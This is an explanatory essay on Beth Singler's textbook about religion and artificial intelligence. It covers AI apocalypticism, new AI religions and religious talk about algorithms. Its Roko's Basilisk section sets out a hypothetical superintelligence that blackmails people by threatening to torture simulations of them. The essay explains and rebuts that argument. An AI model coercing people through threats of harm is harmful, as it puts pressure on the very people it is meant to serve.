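# Beth Singler's Religion and Artificial Intelligence: AI apocalypticism and new religions

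## What is the book, and how does it study AI as a religious object?

*Religion and Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction* is a textbook by Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich. It covers religious people who pray with AI, preach with it, and sometimes see the devil in it, as well as non-religious people whose talk about AI resembles religious talk. The book has eight chapters and twenty case studies. It was published on 31 October 2024, according to Singler's website, and Routledge offers the electronic edition free under a Creative Commons licence. In 2025 it won a book prize from the International Society for Science and Religion, in the category for professionals and educators.

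Singler came to AI from the study of new religious movements (NRMs), the scholarly term for recently founded religious groups that newspapers tend to call cults. Her CV lists an undergraduate thesis on modern Pagan witchcraft, a Cambridge doctorate on the Indigo Children (a New Age idea about a spiritually more evolved kind of person) and work on Jediism, a religion drawn from *Star Wars* that some people entered in the British census. In February 2016 she joined a project on human identity and "nearly human machines" at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, where she did fieldwork among AI technologists. She took up a research fellowship in AI at Homerton College, Cambridge, in 2018 and the post in Zurich in October 2022. Her years with groups that outsiders laugh at influenced the book, in which she does not rush to separate real religions from fake ones.

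### Two words without fixed definitions

Singler doesn't give a fixed definition of religion or AI, which she calls "two objects constantly in motion" (p. 3). Scientific advances, science fiction, salesmanship and charismatic speakers all change what people mean by the two words. Singler and her Zurich colleague Kristina Eiviler quote this description of the two subjects in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion* (2025), a chapter that looks back over Singler's recent work.

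In Singler and Cotter's *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (2020), Singler tells the interviewer, Christopher Cotter, about a friend who said her car had AI because the doors unlocked when she walked up with the keys. Singler notes that this was a sensor. She still includes the mistake in what she studies, because the friend's AI, the robot that takes over the world and the far-future mind that rescues humanity are all ideas of AI that people hold and act on.

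The Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law took the opposite approach in March 2022, when it announced that it would stop using the term "artificial intelligence" because, it said, the term mostly serves to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". Singler and Watts, in their *Introduction* to *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and AI* (2024), admire the ambition but doubt that the rest of society will follow. They treat "religion" in the same way, as a category that societies use to organise themselves and whose boundaries change with time and interest. In a Portuguese review of Singler's book, *Singler, Beth. Religion and Artificial Intelligence, 2024. 228p* (Cruz, 2025), the theologian Eduardo Cruz adds that she acknowledges some difficulty with the word, since readers bring an idea of religion from their own experience and some of the movements she discusses would not accept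 the label.

Singler describes the relation between religion and AI as *entanglement*, meaning that they shape each other and nobody can describe one separately from the other. She takes the term from Courtney Bender, an anthropologist of American spirituality, who drew on the philosopher John Dewey's advice to begin with things in their complexity and simplify later. Singler and Watts find early traces of entanglement in the AI literature itself. In 1964 Anatol Rapaport, reviewing one of the first collections of AI papers, wrote that people who denied thought to machines had no ground left except a religious commitment against idolatry. A report on a 1971 workshop divided the field into "True Believers" and "Infidels". These are good finds, but they show only that people in AI used religious vocabulary, often as an insult, which falls short of showing that religion shaped the technology.

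The book uses two further terms to sort much of its material. *Explicit* religion is religion that its participants call by that name, such as a congregation with a prayer app or a group that calls itself a church of AI. *Implicit religion* is Edward Bailey's term for commitments and practices that work like religion among people who do not call them religious. Singler explained how this happens in an interview with the futures magazine FARSIGHT. People who speculate about personhood or human purpose run into questions that religions have been answering for thousands of years, and they absorb the old answers by what she calls "epistemic osmosis". The concept of implicit religion is useful but a little slippery. It applies whatever people say about themselves, so their denials cannot count against it, and the case for using it depends entirely on how close and detailed the likeness to religion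 is.

Three more terms recur throughout the book. Transhumanism is the movement to overcome ageing, suffering and other human limits through technology. Posthumanism, as Singler uses it, means thinking about beings that come after humans or replace them. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. People also use the name for the superintelligent machine itself, as the abstract of Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017) does.

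### Evidence from very small moments

Singler's basic method is participant observation, in which an anthropologist spends time among people, joins in where possible, and writes down what they say and do. She has done this in the UK, the USA and Japan. Much of her material comes from digital ethnography, which applies the same method to forums and social media, and some comes from the question sessions after her public talks.

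Her study of the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" is an example of this approach. She noticed a couple of people using the phrase on Twitter, searched for more, and had found 181 tweets by the time she spoke to Cotter. One of the most popular was about a driver for the ride-hailing firm Lyft who had had a great day and felt blessed by the algorithm. Singler sorted the tweets into seven types. Some people were pleased with a Spotify recommendation, some were pleased that their own videos had spread, some wrote mock prayers, and some complained that they had not been blessed. Three of the tweets referred to her own talks, which she admitted muddled the field site a bit.

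The 181 tweets show that people talk this way, and they give a good idea of what the phrase means to those who use it. A driver's income depends on a ranking system that he cannot see or argue with, and "blessed" is his culture's word for favour from an unseen power. The tweets cannot show how common the feeling is, because Singler collected them for containing the phrase, and there is no count of drivers who explained a good day in some other way. She acknowledges this limit. Singler and Eiviler call the instances "relatively small in number", and she repeated to Cotter the complaint of scientists that she had "spoken to like five people about this". She answers that she is looking for moments in which people can be seen doing something with the concepts of AI and religion at once.

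Tone is a harder problem than numbers because many of these posts are jokes. Singler responds by drawing on her work on the Jedi. Some people wrote "Jedi" on the census form as a prank, and the talk about it then made the religion look more legitimate. This is plausible for the Jedi, but whether it holds for the algorithm is an open question. Online evidence also makes people seem more certain than they are. When Singler collected answers to "Will AI create a religion?" from social media, blogs and published interviews, most were a firm yes or a firm no, and she concluded that this reflected how people offer opinions online.

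The first of Singler's two rules for handling the material is methodological agnosticism, which she takes from the sociologist Eileen Barker and which means describing beliefs without ruling on whether they are true. When an audience member at Greenbelt, a Christian festival in Britain, asked in 2024 whether AI would lead to "fake religions", Singler questioned the assumptions behind the word "fake". In *Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a notice for the transhumanist organisation Terasem, the subject of one of her case studies wished that she would say what she really thinks. She also examines her own position, and writes in *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope* that she has spent much of the past ten years considering where she falls between existential hope and existential despair.

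Singler's second rule is to be suspicious of any claim that AI is "disrupting" everything. She borrows "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Religions have met new technologies before, and a scholar who assumes a revolution will miss what is old in the reaction to AI. Singler still uses the word herself, however. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Religion For the Religious Studies Scholar* (2017), the article from which the book partly grew, bases the first of its three arguments on the disruption that AI may bring to society, and the title of her current Zurich project includes "Reciprocal Disruption".

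### Rejection, adoption and adaptation

The first half of the book groups religious responses to AI into three kinds, with a chapter for each. In the 2020 interview, Singler described them as something like overlapping stages. A religion is wary of a new technology, then makes its own version and issues a press release (as the Church of England did for an Alexa feature that recited the Lord's Prayer), and eventually uses the technology without remark. Singler pointed out that the first printed books were Bibles, and that over time they were just books. The book instead treats the three as modes of engagement that can exist side by side, even within one faith. In his review, *Beth Singler, Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (Lemasters, 2024), the philosopher Ryan Lemasters highlights her warning that each case is "a religious response to AI, not the religious response".

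**Rejection.** The chapter opens with Sophia, a humanlike robot from Hanson Robotics to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship. Singler follows the online arguments about what robot rights mean in a country that limits women's rights. She also addresses the view that Islam forbids AI, which Lemasters says she shows to be false as a blanket statement, since AI is already present at the hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. Some Muslims do consider humanlike machines *haram*, or forbidden, because of the Islamic prohibition on depicting the human form. According to UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, imams and sheikhs on YouTube give various answers on whether the prohibition covers androids. Some Christians, with the story of original sin in mind, ask whether AI is forbidden knowledge or a ploy of the devil. Not all the objections are theological. A summary of a podcast with Singler,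 Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Belief in the future* (2025), mentions groups that turn down robot priests because they cost too much.

Some secular people also reject religion when they discuss AI. Singler has watched secular transhumanists online deride "religionists" and "goddists" for believing in sky-gods and magic, and some of the people who told her that AI would never create a religion reasoned that religion is a leftover from a less evolved humanity. The best evidence is the treatment of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. AI technologists mocked him, and Singler and Watts report that the mockery seemed only to grow once his religious life came out, which included a period as a mystic Christian priest. His faith had no bearing on whether LaMDA was sentient, but it reassured onlookers that he had been a crank all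 along.

Singler's cases of **adoption** include prayer apps such as Hallow, sermons written with generative AI, and robots that perform religious tasks or take a godlike form. *Review and Response for Religion and Artificial Intelligence by Dr. Beth Singler*, by the organisation AI and Faith, highlights the mechanical elephants that now replace live ones in some Hindu rituals. Practitioners themselves question whether such uses are authentic, for instance whether Alexa can pray for anyone. Singler is more concrete about the apps, which bring a business model into believers' religious practice. Developers test and optimise them for regular use and fit them to each user's spiritual goals, much as they would a fitness app, and some companies have been careless or worse with what users tell them.

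**Adaptation** means the quiet changes people make because AI is around, often without deciding anything about AI. It is the vaguest of the three, and Cruz thinks it is perhaps the hardest to observe. The main example is congregations moving their services online during Covid-19. According to Lemasters, the move changed worshippers' sense of whether a virtual space could be authentic, and declining membership was among the problems that came with it. Singler also describes an "infodemic", a flood of information and misinformation, and connects it with vaccine hesitancy, with congregations that kept meeting in person and spread the virus, and with tension between religions.

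But a service over video link needs no AI. Singler connects the two through the algorithms that choose what believers see on social media, which she thinks carry assumptions about the "correct" version of a religion and nudge users towards it. This connection is indirect, and the lack of a definition of AI matters most here. If AI includes any software that ranks a news feed, nearly any recent change in religious life counts as adaptation to AI. Singler's example of the viral AI-generated picture of the Pope in a coat, which many people took for a photograph, is much clearer.

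Singler wants the category because it helps her challenge the secularisation thesis, the usual account of religion and technology, which predicts that religion declines as science advances. Her cases show religious people continuing to practise their religion with new tools. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects technology to make religion disappear, but surveys would be needed to settle whether fewer people will belong to a religion.

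### The second half, and a complaint about two words

From the fifth chapter on, Singler applies the same scheme to people who place their hopes in future machines. Lemasters quotes her view that transhumanism rejects religion while adopting its rhetoric, stories and ideas about the end of the world. One group can evidently do both, so the three headings work better as labels for acts than for groups. The transhumanism chapter has three cases. The first is about Christians who reject the movement, some of them because they believe altering human genes would spoil a creature made in God's image. The second is about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who did not help to build it. The third is about digital afterlives, which raise the awkward possibility of a heaven owned by a company like Meta. The sixth chapter is about new AI religions, including Theta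 Noir and the Turing Church. The seventh, on posthumanism, covers the golem (the artificial servant of Jewish legend), the video game *NieR: Automata*, and arguments over whether AI systems have consciousness, sentience or souls.

Cruz's main objection concerns this half of the book, where he finds it unclear how transhumanism differs from posthumanism. He would rather treat them as two "tribes", the first made up mainly of technologists and the second of scholars in cultural studies. His complaint about the vocabulary is fair. In cultural theory, "posthumanism" commonly means a critique of human-centred thinking, and readers who expect that meaning will be puzzled by a chapter on golems and chatbots. Singler knows this sense of the word, since the abstract of her article *The AI Creation Meme* (2020) lists critical post-humanism, speculative post-humanism and transhumanism separately.

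Still, Singler distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism. She told Cotter that transhumanism is the idea of improving humanity through technology, perhaps until we are no longer the same form of human, while posthumanism concerns a state in which "we're so completely different we're not even similar at all". AI and Faith's reviewer found much the same contrast in the book, between making human life better and longer and the belief that humans will, and even should, give way to something else. The border is blurred because, on Singler's account, enough improvement turns transhumanism into posthumanism.

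Cruz's two tribes would not fix that, because he sorts people by profession and Singler is sorting ideas about the future. The engineers and forum users who argue over whether a chatbot has a soul are not scholars of cultural studies, so his scheme would put them with the transhumanists. Yet many of them have no interest in improving human beings and are asking about a different kind of being. Singler could have met most of the complaint with a sentence warning readers about the other meaning of "posthumanism".

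## Why does Singler read talk of superintelligence as apocalyptic?

Singler uses "apocalypse" as scholars of religion do, to mean a story in which the old world ends and a better one replaces it, rather than in the everyday sense of a catastrophe. *AI apocalypticism* is the expectation that advanced AI will end the present human condition, in catastrophe, in paradise, or in one followed by the other. The term therefore covers people who expect machines to abolish death as well as people who expect machines to kill everybody.

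### Geraci's pattern

Singler takes the pattern from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. In his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci found the same story in the popular writings of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as in ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

The apocalyptic pattern starts with a feeling that the present world is wrong. The ancient writers complained of oppressors, while Moravec and Kurzweil complain of the body, because a biological brain learns slowly and then dies. Next, something intervenes in history. In Revelation it is God, while for Moravec and Kurzweil it is evolution or technological progress. They expect the exponential growth of computing to produce a human-level AI and, soon after, one far beyond us, which is the Singularity. A perfected world follows. Moravec imagines intelligence sweeping across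 the universe in a "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil describes the universe "waking up". Finally, the faithful get new bodies. In the religious version God raises the righteous in glorified flesh, while in the AI version mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, gives people machine bodies that need not age.

Geraci finds a parallel even for the two-stage ending of Revelation, in which Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the Earth. In the technological version, machines first make a paradise for humans and then supersede biological life. This is his most striking parallel, because many people hope for a better future but few expect it to come in two stages. The ancient apocalypses also separate the righteous from the wicked, whereas the machines in this scheme don't judge anyone. In 2010, a forum user introduced a machine that does, in a thought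 experiment known as Roko's Basilisk.

In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali objects that Geraci's account leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism. Singler makes a milder point, telling FARSIGHT that in Europe and North America a Protestant, Western European sensibility mostly shapes the idea of AI as a god, and that other religions have their own versions.

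In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a chapter in the *Cambridge Companion* that Singler and Watts edited, Noreen Herzfeld calls AI a millenarian project, after the movements that await the second coming of Christ or some other rescue. Such movements flourish when a society is under stress, because they promise a solution from outside. Herzfeld argues that AI resembles them because its ultimate goal, a machine equal to human intelligence, "always seems to be in the future". I put little weight on that likeness, since every unfinished engineering project has its goal in the future, and AI researchers, unlike people waiting for Christ, are building the thing they wait for. Her point about stress is more useful, because it directs attention to what people dislike about the present.

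### Hope at a conference, despair on a forum

In a 2019 article in the journal *Zygon*, Singler looked at two groups with this question in mind. One was the people at a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university, which she attended in 2016. The conference took place during the match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and one speaker was pleased because the result had won him a bet. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates ran the event. It drew 50 to 60 people, with about four men for every woman, and most were young white students of philosophy or the sciences.

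Singler calls what she heard there *existential hope*. A speaker she names only as E told the audience that they had an ethical duty to phase out suffering in all sentient beings. E acknowledged that Buddhists had the idea first, but argued that technology could now raise the level of happiness people are born with. Someone brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower ranks content with a drug. E replied that low mood goes with defeat and subordination, so happier people would be more active and harder to rule, and would want to explore. The discussion then turned to beings who would no longer suffer or die, might not be recognisably human, and would leave Earth.

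The society was also looking for a single ethical rule to guide all others. This sounded to Singler like theologians describing God as the ground of all goodness. When she suggested this in a session for newcomers, the members strongly denied it.

Singler's example of *existential despair* is LessWrong, an online forum for "refining the art of human rationality". Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, works on how to make a future superintelligence safe for humanity. Singler mostly read the forum without posting. In its 2016 survey, 84.2% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without religion. Many of these unbelievers presumably grew up around some religion, which fits her suggestion that old religious answers carry over into secular talk.

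The labels "hope" and "despair" describe the particular conversations better than they describe the groups. LessWrong's members also discuss how a friendly superintelligence could make human life wonderful, and Singler says that the conference's hope rested on anxiety about the world as it is. Her evidence, from one conference weekend and one notorious LessWrong thread, shows that both moods exist and how people express them, but not which is more common among people who think about AI.

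Singler reads both groups as prophets in the biblical sense. A prophet who foretells ruin is mainly telling people what is wrong with them and what they must do about it. Kurzweil has promised that after the Singularity we will be funnier, better at music and sexier, which is also a criticism of how we are now. E told the young academics in the room that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". On and around LessWrong, people were urged to work on AI safety or fund it. Some effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income until they retire, which Singler compares to a tithe.

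The comparison with a tithe is apt. But almost any forecast of harm, including a flood warning, leads to a call to action, so such a call can't by itself make someone a prophet. The moral comment that people are badly made is better evidence, because a flood warning contains no such judgment.

Singler explains the anxiety with the anthropologist Mary Douglas's idea of dirt as "matter out of place". Soil is fine in a flower bed but disgusts us on a dinner plate, because there it breaches a boundary. Singler suggests that AI disturbs people as *mind out of place*, because they perceive a mind where they expect none. When Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles in October 2018, people on Twitter responded with pleas to kill it now and jokes about Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

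The idea of "mind out of place" explains well why people shudder at a jumping robot. It explains less well the fear that comes from an argument about what a capable system might do, since someone could accept that argument while believing that the system has no mind. Many people also chat happily with machines that seem to have minds, so mind out of place doesn't always cause dread.

### Roko's Basilisk

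The strangest mind out of place in Singler's material is a hypothetical future AI. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued in a post that such an AI might punish people living now. The argument relies on some decision theory, which the LessWrong wiki entry *Roko's basilisk* explains in detail.

The starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each. If both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so a player who follows causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, will defect. But suppose a player faces an exact copy of herself. Both will make the same move, so she will get $10 if she cooperates and $1 if she defects. Yudkowsky devised *timeless decision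 theory* to get such cases right. Two agents who follow it, and who know enough about how the other decides, can cooperate without communicating, even if one of them lives long after the other.

Roko saw that the same link might carry threats:

1. Alice knows exactly how Bob will make decisions, although Bob isn't born yet. She knows that he will do things she likes if she leaves him money and things she hates if she doesn't. Her knowledge lets his threat work on her before he exists.
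2. Now put a superintelligence in Bob's place, one that pursues what humanity would want after further moral progress. (Yudkowsky's name for this goal is "coherent extrapolated volition".)
3. Such an AI would do immense good, so it would want to come into existence as early as possible.
4. It might therefore commit itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future, and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them.
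5. It would aim especially at people who had thought of this argument, because they are the ones best able to picture its reasoning and so to feel the threat.

Dying first would not help, because the AI could run a perfect simulation of a dead person and torture that. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) explains that people at LessWrong tended to hold that an exact duplicate of you is you. Anyone who reads the argument is supposedly in danger from then on, which is why it is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

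Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI like the Basilisk, but many retellings turn his story into a recruitment pitch in which people must help build the AI or suffer. When another user remarked that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the doors of Yudkowsky's institute than donations, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob. Singler reports accusations that the Basilisk was a way to raise money for AI research, which are wrong about what Roko was doing, and notes that critics might liken such gifts to the indulgences of the medieval Church.

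Yudkowsky replied within hours, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think about superintelligences that might blackmail them in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive. He then deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years. He said the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and Roko had mentioned a person at the institute who had terrible nightmares. The ban made the Basilisk famous. *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and since LessWrong's members could not discuss it on their own site, outsiders told the story instead.

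Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had been foolish to shout. He said he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had feared that some unknown variant might work, and saw no reason to leave up an idea that could do readers no good. His original comment doesn't fit this account perfectly, since he wrote there that one must be clever to have "a genuinely dangerous thought". But in the same comment he also doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk. I think the later account is broadly believable, though it makes his first reaction sound calmer than it was.

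### The wager in numbers

Several forum members noticed that the argument resembled Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that a sensible person should live as if God exists, because it is better to risk losing some earthly pleasures than eternal happiness.

The Basilisk can frighten people in the same way without infinite stakes. Suppose you would lose 100 units of whatever you value by helping to build the AI, and 10^12 units (a trillion) if it punished you for refusing. You think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that such an AI will ever punish you. The expected loss from refusing is then one billionth of a trillion, or 1,000 units. That is ten times what you would lose by helping, so apparently you should help, even though you are almost certain that the threat is empty. Yudkowsky had already coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for this sort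 of trap, in which a huge stake outweighs a tiny probability.

*Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020), a blog post, points out that the definition of the Basilisk is arbitrary, and that one could equally imagine an AI that tortures the families of those who didn't help. The most damaging rival to the Basilisk is an AI that punishes people *because* they helped it. If this rival has the same one-in-a-billion chance and inflicts the same punishment, refusing to help still has an expected loss of 1,000, but helping now has an expected loss of 1,100, made up of the original 100 plus 1,000 from the rival. The argument therefore no longer gives a reason to help.

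Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal, who has to explain why we should bet on his God rather than a jealous rival god. A defender of the Basilisk could reply that the two AIs are not equally likely. In this example, helping becomes worthwhile again if the Basilisk is more than 10% likelier than its rival. But nobody can estimate one-in-a-billion chances that precisely.

The Basilisk also differs from Pascal's God in that people who give in to it make it more likely to exist, whereas the gambler's decision has no effect on whether God exists. The Basilisk's threat is aimed only at people who know about it, so ignorance is a defence. Canopy Forum compares the Basilisk to an old Christian debate about whether those who never heard of Christianity could be saved. Missionaries believe they help people by telling them about Christianity, but if Roko's argument were sound, passing it on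 would harm those who heard it.

The biggest difference is that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone, because the past is fixed and torture uses up resources. The Basilisk's only motive is to create an incentive, whereas God can punish for the sake of justice. Timeless decision theory could give the AI a motive, since it lets an agent keep a commitment that no longer benefits it, but Yudkowsky answers that this would also require people to know the AI's reasoning in more depth than any human does. Without that knowledge, the AI does best if people believe the threat and it then does nothing. He adds that a sensible agent would adopt a policy of ignoring blackmail, which removes the reason for threatening it.

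### Why Singler calls it implicit religion

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler is interested in the argument's debt to older religious arguments, the uproar on the forum, and how people expected the Singularity to be a being with wishes and a temper. Her interest doesn't depend on the argument being sound. The people involved set rationality against religion, and Orbiter quotes her as finding it interesting that an "explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes".

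Members had already seen the likeness themselves. AI and Faith's reviewer highlights a comment in the book from a LessWrong user who had met the same idea in Sunday school, which taught that God punishes those who hear his word and do not believe. The Sunday school lesson is a closer match than Pascal's wager because in it, too, the danger begins with hearing the message.

The comment is good evidence that the resemblance isn't just a scholar's invention, but it is weaker evidence of religious commitment. A user who says he heard this one in Sunday school may well be explaining why he doesn't believe it now. According to the LessWrong wiki, most commenters rejected Roko's argument at the time, and the articles describing a terrified community cite little except the ban itself. Singler does cite a Twitter exchange from June 2018 in which someone vows not to have children if an AI would make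 them suffer "in a Roko's basilisk way", so a few people seem to have taken the argument seriously. The giving pledge seems a better place to look for implicit religion around LessWrong, since people organise their lives around it.

### Christian critics, digital heavens and accelerationists

Singler sees transhumanism as related to Christianity, but the Christians in her chapter on it see it as a rival. Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023) quotes a typical statement of their case by the writer Wesley J. Smith. He argues that transhumanists are materialists and utopians who think people can achieve immortality for themselves, while Christians know that the world is fallen and receive eternal life through God's mercy. Smith means this to show that the two worldviews have nothing in common. Yet his contrasts work only because both promise an escape from death, and he is disputing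 who provides it.

AI and Faith's reviewer, also a Christian, is more sympathetic and agrees with transhumanists that "this world is not how it should be". But the reviewer has doubts about digital afterlives, in which a person's mind goes on living in a computer. The reviewer asks what would happen to the dead if a natural disaster destroyed the servers, and whether an upload would keep what it is like to be me or just be a copy. The second question is harder, and it also applies to the Basilisk, because the hope of uploading and the threat of the Basilisk both depend on a perfect copy of me being me. If it isn't, uploading can't take me to heaven, and an AI that tortures my simulation is torturing somebody else.

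The book also compares two groups who disagree about how fast to build AI, and Cruz reports that Singler finds a distinct implicit religiosity in each. Singler contrasts the hope of effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as quickly as possible and expect it to bring abundance, with the despair of their opponents, who fear that it will cause human extinction.

Other writers go much further in likening accelerationism to effective altruism. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* places the two about an inch apart on an imaginary map of ideologies five feet wide. AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers, is three feet away. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres, a critic who has studied these communities for years, calls their quarrel a "clash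 of eschatologies" (rival doctrines of how the world ends) inside one "secular religion". In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named the whole group TESCREAL, after seven movements from transhumanism to longtermism.

People inside the bundle complain that the label is too broad, and on this point they are right. Two people who both want to fill the galaxy with happy minds and differ only about the risks on the way do hold similar views. But someone can fear that AI will kill everyone without wanting to upload their mind, settle other planets or live for ever. That person fears a catastrophe but isn't hoping for a paradise, so Singler's looser comparison, which lets each group have its own religiosity, describes them better than a single secular religion does.

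## Which groups count as new AI religions, and can AI make a religion?

Accelerationists and their opponents would mostly reject the word "religion". A few small groups accept it, or at least play with it, and Singler devotes the sixth chapter of her book to them. Scholars have no fixed test for a new religious movement (NRM), but they look for certain signs. AI and Faith mentions physical separation from the rest of society, a sharp distinction between insiders and outsiders, and a charismatic leader with central authority, as in the Unification Church or the People's Temple. Transhumanism as a whole lacks these signs, but the same article counts several groups within it, including the Turing Church and Theta Noir, as arguably NRMs, because scholars are changing their idea of an NRM now that groups form online.

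Singler includes jokers as well as earnest believers. Lemasters quotes her aim of exploring "both intentional and playful efforts to develop AI religions". In *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), Singler explains why jokes matter, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber's view that authority rests on charisma, rational rules or tradition. Studies of new religions usually concentrate on the founder's charisma. Singler argues that online talk, such as discussion of the Jedi census entries, can supply a tradition because newcomers can refer to past conversations.

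### Three groups and the gods they expect

Way of the Future is an awkward case for that theory because it was much discussed but did not last. According to *Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026), the Silicon Valley engineer Anthony Levandowski founded it as a church in 2015 and became widely known for it in 2017. Its stated mission was to help bring about "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". Levandowski announced a revival in November 2023, but Ritter's University of Zurich article, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the church as disbanded.

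Levandowski told *Wired* that his god would not be a traditional one of thunder and lightning. He reasoned that a machine that can do everything a god can do is, for all practical purposes, a god. In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, Singler compares this reasoning to the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by how well it converses. She adds that religious believers would find the idea ridiculous because they think people cannot create a god, while someone who thinks humans invented every god has no reason to object to one more.

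The Turing Church has a much fuller theology. The futurist Giulio Prisco co-founded it, and it grew out of several online transhumanist spaces and an earlier group, the Order of Cosmic Engineers. The closest it has to a doctrinal text is Prisco's *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018), which he calls a "loose collection of ideas, visions, and tales". He expects our descendants to find gods among the stars, build gods, become gods themselves and use technology to resurrect the dead. He thinks the scientific worldview has deprived many people of a sense of purpose, and he wants to "hack religion", partly by using existing faiths to carry new spiritual ideas. He is also involved with the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Singler gives no membership figure for the church.

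*Tales* offers two models of God. The *Natural God* emerges from intelligent life inside the universe and gradually gains complete mastery of space and time. As far as anyone on Earth can tell, this God does not exist yet. The *Sysop God* (short for "systems operator") would have to exist already, because it runs our universe as a simulation from a higher level of reality, and we are information in its computer.

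Other futurists dislike calling a Sysop a god. Mitchell Howe objected in an online FAQ that a Sysop would not expect worship, would take orders from mortals and could not claim credit for creating the universe. But Howe was discussing Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a machine that people might build one day. Prisco's operator computes our whole reality, so it created our universe, and there is no reason to think it takes orders from us. Singler treats the two as the same when she says that, if Howe is right, praise would not influence the god behind a simulated universe.

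Theta Noir is the hardest of the three to classify. Vernon (2023), in *AI*, describes it as an artist collective of "creatives and entrepreneurs" who hope that advanced AI will heal the supposed split between science and religion. Its co-founder Mika Johnson wants to work with artists on spaces where meeting an AI feels magical instead of cold and scientific. The group tries to encourage wonder at new technology to counter fear. It could be called a religion or an art project, and its members may be content not to decide.

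The three groups want different things from a machine. Levandowski's god is a very capable being made by humans. Prisco wants the dead to be brought back to life, which puts him much closer to Christianity, and he openly says that Christianity and transhumanism have a lot in common. Theta Noir looks forward to a change in how people feel about science. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What if AI and religion had a converging relationship*, a podcast summary, suggests that groups like these seem fringe but point to wider hopes and anxieties. That may be true, but a handful of founders with unusual ideas can't show how many other people share them.

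### Fear, stereotype, mockery

According to Lemasters, Singler finds that the public tends to fear new religious movements at first, then stereotype them, and finally make fun of them. The groups that newspapers called cults in the 1960s later became stock material for comedy. Singler argues that AI movements are subject to the same forces of "fear and parody" (p. 159).

The forces are there, but the order looks different. Mockery of AI churches came early, and many people first heard of them through an amusing news item. In October 2017 the technology site VentureBeat ran a headline predicting an AI god by 2042, with its own bible, and asking readers whether they would worship it. People fear a group only when it is large or strange enough to threaten somebody's children, and the AI churches never were. The serious alarm came in 2025, in stories about people who had private spiritual conversations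 with chatbots and who mostly belonged to no group.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

People also use religious language about AI outside any church. Singler sorted 181 "blessed by the algorithm" tweets, dated September 2014 to October 2019, into seven types. Nineteen tweets fall under two types, so the second column below adds up to 200.

| Type of tweet | This type only | Including mixed tweets |
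|---|---|---|
| The success or failure of users' own content | 31 | 40 |
| How well a platform's recommendations suited the user | 19 | 29 |
| Good or bad luck in gig work, such as driving for Lyft | 33 | 36 |
| "Blessed", with no context given | 54 | 55 |
| Extra religious language or emojis | 15 | 26 |
| Complaints | 7 | 10 |
| Science fiction references | 3 | 4 |

Only 26 of the 181 tweets contain anything religious beyond the phrase itself. The tweets with no context, the largest group, can sound the most devout, but 32 of them were replies to somebody's post about their views or recommendations. The Lyft driver's remark is also second-hand. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, overheard it and tweeted it in March 2018, and the replies and retweets produced the biggest spike in the collection.

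The study lists ways to win the algorithm's favour. The earliest tweet said a chewing gum brand's Facebook updates would be blessed because the company had money. Other people credited luck or being chosen, some recommended prayer or virtue, and one suspected a deal with the devil. Singler points out that nearly all of these are familiar ways to approach a god. Some users wrote of "algorithm gods", and she connects the plural with their knowledge that each platform has its own algorithm. A search for "cursed by the algorithm" over the same period found only seven tweets.

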